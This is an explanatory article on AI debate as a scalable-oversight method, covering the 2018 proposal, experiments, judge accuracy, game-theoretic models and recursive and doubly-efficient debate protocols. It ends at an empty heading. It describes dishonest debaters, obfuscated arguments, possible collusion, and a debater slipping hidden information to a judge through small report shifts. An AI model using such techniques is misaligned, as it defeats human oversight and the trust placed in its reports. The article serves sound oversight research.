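# Debate between AI systems with different objectives: when a judge can learn the truth, and how diverse the debaters must be

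## How AI debate works and what a judge hopes to learn from it

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two or more of them, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than the debaters, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer to believe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to assess directly. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists debate among the field's primary approaches.

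Checking an AI's answer is already difficult in practice. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one taking a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when consulted, the experts who had supplied the problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model had been correct. AI errors also get through. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company posted AI-written papers on 372 mathematics problems in October 2026 and withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

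In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on human judgment, people rate the model's outputs and training adjusts the model towards higher ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, this training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. Debate assigns the job of finding faults in the model's outputs to a second AI system that is as able as the first.

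### The 2018 proposal

A round begins when both debaters see a question. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same, since nobody assigns sides. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The judge may be told, for example, to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries only to raise its own probability of winning.

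Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge hadn't considered, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters pursue a single line of dispute rather than listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the time of year. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bob's case for Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best choice.

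The judge can therefore decide after seeing only a small part of the possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this with an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur could not say which moves were good, but the winner is probably the better player. In the 2018 paper, they also use complexity theory to study how far debate can narrow the set of arguments a judge must see.

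The proposal uses self-play for training, in which a model improves by playing against itself. Both debaters run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so neither is much stronger than the other. Because human time is expensive, developers can train another model to predict the human verdicts and let it judge most of the rounds. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

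The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, as in a ten-dollar bet between two friends. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both acted honestly, so that both could gain at once, like two colleagues who share a bonus if their project succeeds. They worried that, because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, the debaters might collude on statements that sounded consistent but were all false.

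Self-play should lead to an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the right is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the left is another, because a driver who switched sides alone would only put himself in danger. An equilibrium doesn't guarantee true answers. If a judge always favoured the longer speech, two debaters who padded every statement to the limit would be in equilibrium, and the verdict would have nothing to do with the question. Irving and colleagues hope that with a good enough judge, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium. This depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

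### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in prose, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so Irving and colleagues tried the debate game on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier they had trained to identify a digit from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

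Both debaters saw the whole image, and the judge began with none of it. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each declared its digit, then they took turns revealing single pixels, up to the same total of six or four. Neither could lie about a pixel, though the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. At the end, the judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the pixels it had seen. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), an announcement for general readers, gives the example of a 5 that one debater tries to pass off as a 6. That debater reveals the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no stroke.

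When the liar had to declare its digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The researchers played out all nine possible false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. This guards against the possibility that the judge did better merely because it had two digits to choose between instead of ten. When the liar could change its claim during the game, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

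The digit experiment favoured honesty in one important respect, because all the evidence was genuine, whereas a debater who argues in words can invent it. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. The players could say anything they liked, and each could reveal one real pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won, but the researchers played only informally and left proper experiments for later. The debaters in the digit experiment also did no learning. A search program chose their moves by trying out thousands of continuations against the judge itself, so the results show what near-perfect play achieves, but not whether training would produce such play.

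### Judging without an opponent

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers need to know how well the judge does without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that people who use a single model's answers are in much the same situation. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, question it on a point or two, and then decide whether to believe it.

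In the original experiment, human experts stood in for the AI, and the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model actively misleads its raters. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. A more recent comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found no benefit from a lone expert, as accuracy was 51.25% before the consultancy and 48.75% after it.

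Some of debate's advantage in such comparisons may arise because the consultant can be made to defend an answer it would never have given, which makes it a poor stand-in for an AI that is trying to be right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore used open consultancy, in which the AI works out its own answer and then defends it. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for deciding whether to add an opponent to a system in ordinary use, while consultancy with assigned answers is closer to a test against a deceptive system.

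### When a verdict is informative

A judge's accuracy does not settle how much anyone should believe a particular verdict. A verdict is informative when it is likelier if it is true than if it is false, so that learning it should change one's belief. Let *t* be the probability that the judge upholds a claim that is true, and *f* the probability that the judge upholds a claim that is false. The judge's approval is informative if *t* is greater than *f*. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new belief of someone who started with a belief of *p* and learns that the judge upheld the claim:

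new belief = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose the true side wins 70% of debates, so that *t* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.3. After a claim wins its debate, someone who gave it a 50% chance of being true should move to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%. Someone who gave it a 10% chance should move to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. Out of 1,000 claims with a 10% chance of being true, 100 are true and 900 are false. The judge upholds 70 of the true ones and 270 of the false ones, so only 70 of the 340 winning claims are true. Winning roughly doubles such a claim's chances, but it is still probably false. If it had lost, the belief should have dropped from 10% to about 4.5%.

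The two error rates can differ. A judge who upholds 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones is also right 70% of the time when half the claims are true, but this judge's approval raises a 50% belief that a claim is true to only 64%. The judge's rejection is much more informative, since it lowers the same belief to 17%. Elasky and colleagues found that debate mainly reduces the approval of wrong answers. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of debater and judge, and in those three a critic reduced this rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rejection of right answers roughly unchanged. If the judge in the example upheld 40% of false claims instead of 50%, approval would raise a 50% belief to 69%.

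The calculation assumes that the verdict adds information to what one already knew. A judge who always votes for the answer that looked more likely at the start may have a good record on easy questions, but has no reason to be more confident after the debate than before it. A repeated debate must also add information. Two independent verdicts for the same claim, each 70% reliable, should raise confidence in it from 50% to about 84%. If the second debate merely reproduces the mistakes of the first, confidence should stay at the 70% reached after the first verdict.

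### What debaters want, what they know and which mistakes they share

Whether verdicts are informative depends partly on how the debaters differ. They can differ in what they want (diversity of objectives), what they know (diversity of knowledge), and which mistakes they make (diversity of errors). Two debaters can differ greatly in one of these ways and not at all in the others.

Suppose two copies of one model debate whether two medicines are safe together. Their objectives are completely opposed, because one can win only if the other loses, but both learned from the same texts. If those texts omit the trial that revealed a dangerous interaction, the copy arguing that the combination is dangerous cannot cite it. If the model tends to misread a certain unit of dosage, both copies will probably misread it, including the one that would benefit from exposing the error. Each copy may know far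 more than the judge, which is the gap debate is meant to bridge, but nothing that the other copy doesn't. Self-play on shared weights, as in the 2018 proposal, produces debaters of this kind.

Debaters can also share an objective but differ in knowledge, as when models from two developers, trained on different data, both try to give the right answer. One would expect their errors to differ too, though not always. On one of the physics problems of Chandra and colleagues, about a four-dimensional spacetime, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 both used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. One shared error is little evidence that two models tend to fail together. Error correlation measures how much more often two systems are wrong on the same questions than chance would predict. If two systems each fail on 20% of questions and their failures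 are unrelated, they will fail together on 4%. If they fail together on 15%, then in most cases where one is wrong, the other is wrong too and cannot correct it.

### Cooperative discussion

Much of the research called "multi-agent debate" is about a different procedure, cooperative multi-agent discussion, in which AI systems exchange answers and revise them to reach agreement. No system is rewarded for defeating another, and there is usually no judge. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes the two by purpose: competing arguments help a judge assess an answer, whereas discussion is supposed to improve the models' joint answer.

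*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential version. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, and then answer again. In one example, the copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another gave the correct total, 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 67.0% for a single copy, 69.0% for a majority vote among copies that had not seen one another's answers, and 81.8% for three copies debating over two rounds.

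These copies had the same aim and the same knowledge, and they gave different answers because a language model chooses its words partly at random. They therefore did not share all their mistakes, which is enough for a group to outperform its members. It is less clear that discussion causes the gain. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared discussion with plain majority voting on seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote*, and attribute most of the improvement to the vote. With five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one copy alone, 73.8% for the best form of discussion and 76.9% for a vote without discussion.

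Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical model to explain this, in which each copy treats the others' answers as evidence and updates its belief accordingly. Right and wrong answers influence it equally, so its belief in the correct answer may rise or fall in a given round, but the expected value stays the same. This result depends on the symmetry between right and wrong answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with other researchers' proof that discussion converges on the truth if a correct answer is present at the start, and tries to break the symmetry by having one model lead while the others support it. Competitive debate breaks the symmetry differently, by rewarding one side for finding flaws in the other's answer and leaving the decision to a judge with no stake in either.

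## When honesty is the winning strategy

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, so it may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy way to win. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer who relied on debate would have to show separately that training had made an AI system good at the game and that a system good at the game is mostly honest.

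### How a lie loses

Suppose one debater tells the judge that a train will reach the airport by nine on Sunday, when no trains run on Sundays. The opponent looks up the timetable and quotes it to the judge. The liar loses because the claim has a flaw that someone can state, the opponent finds the flaw and benefits from revealing it, and the judge recognises it. Any of these conditions can fail to hold.

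Some misleading arguments contain no false statement. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The opponent then had to attack the whole approach, which is harder than denying a fact. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski assumes that an explanation of the fault always exists, and calls it a defeater. Demski reasons that if a proposal violates someone's values, it should be possible to explain to that person how. Demski makes the same assumption about bad objections, and about bad objections to objections.

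A debater may be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. One of the OpenAI puzzles asked which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Elizabeth Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and conclude that one pipe had the higher pressure and squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not locate the error. This is an obfuscated argument, one known to contain a flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. The original theory ruled out such arguments by assuming an honest debater who could simulate an exponential number of computing steps, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving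 and Piliouras, 2023) points out. Even a simple flaw can go unnoticed if both debaters have the same blind spot.

The opponent must also gain by speaking up, which is why the game is zero-sum. Vojtěch Kovařík, whom Demski's essay quotes, imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if a confused judge makes both sides lose. Debaters who care about something besides winning may have other reasons to keep quiet.

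Finally, the judge has to recognise the flaw. In another OpenAI puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. A debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the total displacement of the ice and air does not, and the water would spill only if the total increased. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could choose the meaning of "displacement" that made that step true. Explaining the trick took more words than the judge could easily follow. Barnes and colleagues responded by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was before the challenge. The copy had to choose a meaning without knowing which step was under attack.

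Judges may also resist a good argument because of what they already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), debate raised accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% among sceptical judges who started with the wrong view.

Even if no step fails, the debate has to end somewhere. If every argument, including every honest one, has some convincing reply, the last speaker wins. Demski tried to discourage false replies by giving a debater one point for a convincing refutation and taking away two if the opponent then refuted it. A false reply that meets a refutation with probability *r* would earn 1 − 2*r* on average, so it would gain points on average only if *r* were below one half. In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this cannot work if convincing replies never run out. The game would then have no way to distinguish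 honest statements from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium. Shah argued that honesty is the only equilibrium if the dishonest side runs out of replies before the debate ends. Demski largely agreed, but still hoped that false replies to honest arguments are harder to find than true replies to dishonest ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives that hope some support, although a model can believe something false.

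### Kovařík and Carey's feature debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a game in which debaters cannot lie about the evidence but can choose which evidence to show. A world is a list of features, *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂, …), each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and an answer in between is a probability.

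Both debaters see the whole world. The judge knows only how likely each possible world is. The debaters announce answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ at the same time, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The judge can inspect a feature, so a false report would cost its author the debate once the opponent pointed it out. At the end, the judge works out *b*, the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit the features revealed. The first debater receives

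|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|

and the second receives the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth-promoting if the winning answer is within ε of the truth in every possible world and at every equilibrium. If ε is 0, optimal debaters always lead the judge to the right answer. A more lenient version averages the error over worlds.

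Suppose a bridge has five parts and is safe only if all five are sound. The judge gives each part an independent 50% chance of being sound, so the judge's initial belief that the bridge is safe is 1/32. The bridge is in fact safe. If each debater has five moves, the one arguing for safety can reveal all five parts, doubling the judge's belief each time until it reaches 1. The other debater can only reveal irrelevant features, such as the colour of the paint. Both debaters can foresee this, so they both give the probability of safety as 1 from the start. The same reasoning applies to any question that depends on at most *N* features when each debater has *N* moves, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone.

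If each debater has only two moves, the debater arguing for safety reveals two sound parts, the opponent reveals the paint, and the judge's belief ends at 1/8. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 1/8, although both know that the bridge is safe. A debater who honestly answered 1 against an opponent who answered 1/8 would lose by 7/8 of a point. If one part had been cracked, the opponent could have revealed the crack in one move, and the judge would have been right. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one answer takes many more moves to prove than the other.

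Debaters in this model can make no claims beyond the features they reveal, which is part of the trouble. Kovařík and Carey suggest that an important reason real debates might do better is that debaters can make broader claims, which commit them to something the opponent can test. If the debater who called the bridge unsafe had to name the cracked part, the opponent could reveal that part and win.

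Other questions leave the judge uncertain, such as whether an odd number of the five parts are sound. The judge's belief stays at 1/2 until all five have been revealed. Each debater has only four moves and can refuse to help the other reveal the full set, so the best answer is 1/2 in every world, which is always wrong by 1/2. If the judge instead expects nearly every part to be cracked, each sound part revealed switches the judge from near-certainty of one answer to near-certainty of the other, and the last speaker wins.

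This suggests a way to test whether a debate is truth-promoting without knowing the truth. If, under optimal play, the judge's belief ends at 0.3 when one side speaks last and at 0.9 when the other does, then at least one of those beliefs is wrong by 0.3 or more, whatever the truth is. A large difference between the judge's final beliefs under the two speaking orders is a sign that the debate is far from truth-promoting.

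A debater can also stall. Suppose the bridge has a rare defect that would make it unsafe, and an equally rare repair that cancels the defect. The dishonest debater can reveal the defect in one move, which reduces the judge's belief that the bridge is safe to zero, so the honest debater must reveal the repair. If the repair has six components and the judge must see all of them, the honest debater needs six moves to answer that one.

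### Independent evidence and limited arguments

Debate works better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently of the rest, as is roughly true of the pros and cons of a used car. By Bayes' rule, a fact that is four times as likely if the car is reliable as if it isn't multiplies the odds of reliability by four, which is two doublings. Because the facts are independent, we can measure the strength of each in doublings and add them up.

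Suppose the facts in the car's favour are worth 3, 2, 1 and 1 doublings, those against it are worth 2 and 1, and the judge starts at even odds. All the evidence gives 7 − 3 = 4 doublings, or odds of 16 to 1, which is about 94%. With two moves each, the debaters reveal their strongest facts, and the judge reaches 5 − 3 = 2 doublings, or 80%. The order of speaking no longer matters, and there is only one best answer. The judge's remaining error is the difference between the doublings each side has left unrevealed, here 2 − 0 = 2.

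That difference can be large when one side's case consists of many weak facts. Forty facts worth half a doubling each outweigh two facts worth three doublings each by 20 to 6. But in a debate with two moves each, the judge hears 1 doubling against 6 and gives the side with forty facts about a 3% chance of being right. The judge can at least anticipate this problem if the debaters show their strongest evidence first, because a side whose latest fact was worth half a doubling may have many more like it, but none stronger. For the same reason, the judge can stop early once the losing side could not catch up in its remaining moves.

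Kovařík and Carey's other special case limits how much a judge can take in from one argument. Each argument reveals a single binary digit of a feature, which halves the range where its value could lie. The features also matter less and less, with the first responsible for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, and so on. The judge can then get close to the truth without learning everything. If the answer can vary by at most *L* in total, the error after *N* moves each is no more than *L* divided by 2 to the power √*N*, with the root rounded down. For *L* = 1, this is 1/4 after four moves each and 1/16 after sixteen, which is enough for one debater to reveal four digits of each of the four most important features. This result helps little with the bridge, because its fifth part matters as much as its first.

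### Asking why the evidence was chosen

The judge in these models updates on the features shown but ignores why a debater chose to show them, which is called selection neglect. Suppose a company has run eight trials of a drug, each with a 70% chance of success if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and reports three successes. A judge who starts at even odds and treats these as three trials picked at random multiplies the odds by 7/3 three times and becomes 93% confident that the drug works. But the company would report three successes whenever it had at least three, which happens 99% of the time if the drug works and 45% of the time if it doesn't. A judge who allows for this should be only 69% confident.

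An opponent limits the damage by reporting failures. If five trials succeeded and three failed, and each side reports three, the neglectful judge returns to 50%. The company can no longer exaggerate its case, but the judge's estimate is now too low, since the full record would justify about 84%.

In the bridge example, a more careful judge learns the truth from the same transcript. After two moves each, the neglectful judge had seen two sound parts and some paint, and gave the bridge a 1/8 chance of being safe. The careful judge also considers why the opponent showed only paint. The opponent would have shown a crack if there were one, so this judge is certain, correctly, that all five parts are sound and the bridge is safe. Michael and colleagues describe the original proposal as relying on this inference, in which one debater's failure to refute an argument counts as reliable proof of it.

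However, this inference depends on the opponent finding and reporting the cracks. Of the 32 equally likely combinations of sound and cracked parts, one is a safe bridge, and 25 are unsafe bridges with at least two sound parts to show. If the opponent overlooks the cracks in one of those 25, that bridge and the safe one will produce the same kind of transcript, and the judge should be 50% confident that the bridge is safe instead of certain. The careful judge can therefore come to believe a false claim if the opponent misses its flaw or prefers not to mention it, whereas a debater can make the neglectful judge doubt a true claim that takes too long to prove.

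Selection can also shape what the judge believes about matters outside the question. A debater who knows of several cracks, any of which would win the debate, might choose the one that embarrasses a particular contractor. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this kind of freedom in a protocol where one debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation. An opponent can win a challenge only if a report is wrong by more than a set margin. The debater can therefore shift its reports slightly within that margin to pass on unrelated information and still win. It can pass on only a tiny amount per round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work and limits only this strategy.

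### Does the judge have to trust the debaters first?

Suppose a judge can add two numbers but no more, and wants the sum of 3, 9, 4, 7, 8, 2, 6 and 5. The honest debater says 44 and the dishonest one says 46. When asked what each half of the list adds up to, the dishonest debater says 23 and 23. The honest debater disputes the second half, which the dishonest debater then splits into 10 and 13. The honest debater disputes the 13, and the judge adds 6 and 5 and gets 11. Each split halves the list, so about 20 would be enough for a million numbers.

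In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a question posted to the AI Alignment Forum, Demski (2020) doubted that this would work with a judge who simply votes for the likelier answer. The judge has verified only that 6 and 5 make 11. If the judge distrusts both debaters, catching one in an error does not show that the other's total is correct. A debater then gains little by splitting up its sum, and by refusing, it gives the opponent nothing to attack. A judge might instead trust the system, perhaps because the debater who answers first can simply choose the true answer. That judge will accept the first answer and dismiss the objections as probable lies, so the first debater can start lying without being punished. The honest equilibrium therefore seems to depend on trust that removes the reason to stay honest. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but wanted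 to see an argument for it.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied by changing what the judge decides. Once the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they debate only that claim, and whoever wins on it wins the whole debate. The judge only has to assess 6 plus 5, not the total. A debater who neither gives a justification nor challenges the opponent's loses.

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The assumption may be false, but it works as a scoring rule. If an honest debater beats every dishonest one under this rule, honesty is the best strategy, no matter how the judge would score a debate between two liars. In the example, once the judge finds that 13 is wrong, the debater who said 44 wins.

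This answers the objection at equilibrium, because the judge has to follow a rule and doesn't need to trust either debater beforehand. It doesn't show what happens early in training, when both debaters make many false statements. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a debater may not be rewarded for becoming slightly more honest.

Under the rule, a debater who has the right total but makes a mistake in one small sum will lose, so the verdict is informative about the total only if such mistakes are rare. Michael and colleagues dropped the requirement that judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. This let judges vote for the answer they believed, but it also meant that a debater caught lying could still win.

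## Disputes too long for the judge to check

The debate over the sum of eight numbers in the last section was a small example of recursive debate. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks the one it disputes, and they repeat this until the judge can check what is left. Most of the mathematical theory of debate is about how large a claim this procedure can settle and what the debaters must know for it to work.

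### Settling a sum of 1,024 terms

Suppose Alice tells a judge that a company's 1,024 invoices total $51,300, when they actually total $51,200. The judge has time to look up only one invoice. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to give a total for each half of the list, and Bob then picks the half whose total he disputes.

| Round | Alice's two figures | Bob disputes | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
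| 1 | Invoices 1–512: $25,700; 513–1,024: $25,600 | 513–1,024 | $25,500 |
| 2 | Invoices 513–768: $12,900; 769–1,024: $12,700 | 513–768 | $12,800 |
| 3 | Invoices 513–640: $6,400; 641–768: $6,500 | 641–768 | $6,400 |
| 10 | Invoice 703: $40; invoice 704: $160 | 704 | $60 |

In rounds 4 to 9, the disputed part of the list shrinks from 128 invoices to two. In every round, the judge checks that Alice's two figures add up to the total she is defending. At the end, the judge looks up invoice 704 and finds that it is for $60, so Alice loses. In total, the judge does ten additions and looks up one invoice.

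Alice could have spread the extra $100 over both halves, but then both would have been wrong and Bob could have disputed either one. If her total had been correct, she could have given correct figures throughout, and any invoice Bob chose would have matched her figure.

The procedure also works when each step of a calculation depends on the one before. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states the results of a simulation at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

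Bob's part is harder than it looks, because he must know which half is wrong. He can add up invoices himself, but Irving and colleagues also use the method to count the primes below some limit, with the judge testing only one number at the end. If the limit has 60 digits, the fastest counting method they cite would take Bob roughly 10³⁰ steps.

### What debate can settle in principle

Complexity theory classifies questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. In this field, a method is efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, a method whose number of steps is the square of the length needs 10,000 steps, while one whose steps double with every symbol needs about 10³⁰.

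Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an efficient algorithm and asked which questions it could settle with help from AI. If the judge directly checks a single AI's answer, it can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that the judge can check efficiently. Sudoku is an example, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it took a long time to find.

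An opponent lets the judge settle more questions. If Alice claims to have found the shortest route for a delivery van, the judge can't confirm this from the route alone. But if a perfect opponent can't produce a shorter one, Alice is right. Each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions. With optimal play and a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

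The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem as a sign that the judge's limits need not restrict what people can train an AI system to do.

A judge can also check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted AI, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. But Shamir's method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, and nobody can write one for a person's judgement. Researchers therefore treat human judgement as a black box that returns answers. Shamir's theorem fails for computations that consult such a box, but the debate theorem still holds. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) identifies this difference as the reason researchers turned to a second debater.

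### Debaters with ordinary computing power

Real AI systems have limited computing power, and an honest debater might need far more of it than a liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it takes to work out the answer, yet wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the judge also does little work, measured mainly by the number of questions put to human raters. The debaters also need to know how people would answer, but they predict this from their training instead of asking.

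The simplest version uses a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Even if the work has a million steps, the judge consults a human about at most one of them. The debaters don't need to split the work repeatedly, because Alice has committed to every step from the start and Bob can go straight to the error.

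*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on this work, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him far more power than the legislators passing them realised. A few phrases were enough to do this, so a judge working alone would have to study the whole bill to find them. An opponent with Moses's legal skill could point them out to the judge.

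Human raters don't always agree, so Alice may have to predict how likely a rater is to say yes. Suppose a researcher wants a review of evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and predicts a 75% chance that a rater would find such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks several raters. Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

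This rule lets Alice get away with errors too small for Bob to prove, and many small errors could add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the final answer is stable, meaning that if every prediction about human raters is off by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer is off by at most *K* × *δ*, where *K* is a modest number. This assumption can fail, for example, when a review passes only if 100 separate checks all pass. If each check is certain to pass, the review is too, but if each has a 99% chance, the review has only a 37% chance. Errors of 0.01 in the checks produce an error of 0.63 in the review, so *K* is at least 63.

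The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for a job with 10,000 steps. The number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the job, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need millions of samples to settle one disputed step even if *K* were 1, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer. The honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate, but the judge can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

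A more serious limitation is that Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that it can use in a few steps but would need impossibly many steps to justify to a person. Recursive debate could avoid this, because Alice would need to expand only the part that Bob disputes.

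### How much the judge has to read

A judge who checks only one step must still read enough to find out which step it is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this reading in bits, the zeros and ones in which a computer stores text. A question's debate query complexity is the fewest bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

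Suppose a computation consists of *s* elementary operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob gives the number of the operation he says is wrong, which is log₂(*s*) bits long. The judge reads that number, the operation's two inputs and its result, for a total of log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. This is 13 bits for 1,024 operations and about 23 for a million.

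The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. If judging a debate would take many operations, Alice can write those out too, and Bob can point to a mistake in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this step to prove that whenever debate can efficiently settle a question *n* bits long, the judge needs to read only a constant multiple of log₂(*n*) bits.

The judge can't read much less than this. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, using the bits already read to choose the next, has fewer than 2 to the power *ℓ* possible places to look. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so *ℓ* must be at least log₂(*n*).

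For a question of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and harder problems can require a multiple of that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits however complex the problem, but the formula would give 43 bits if the judge's reasoning took as many operations as the square of the question's length. These figures assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Alice can write out the judge's reasoning operation by operation, which she could not do if the judge were a person.

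### One flaw among a thousand steps

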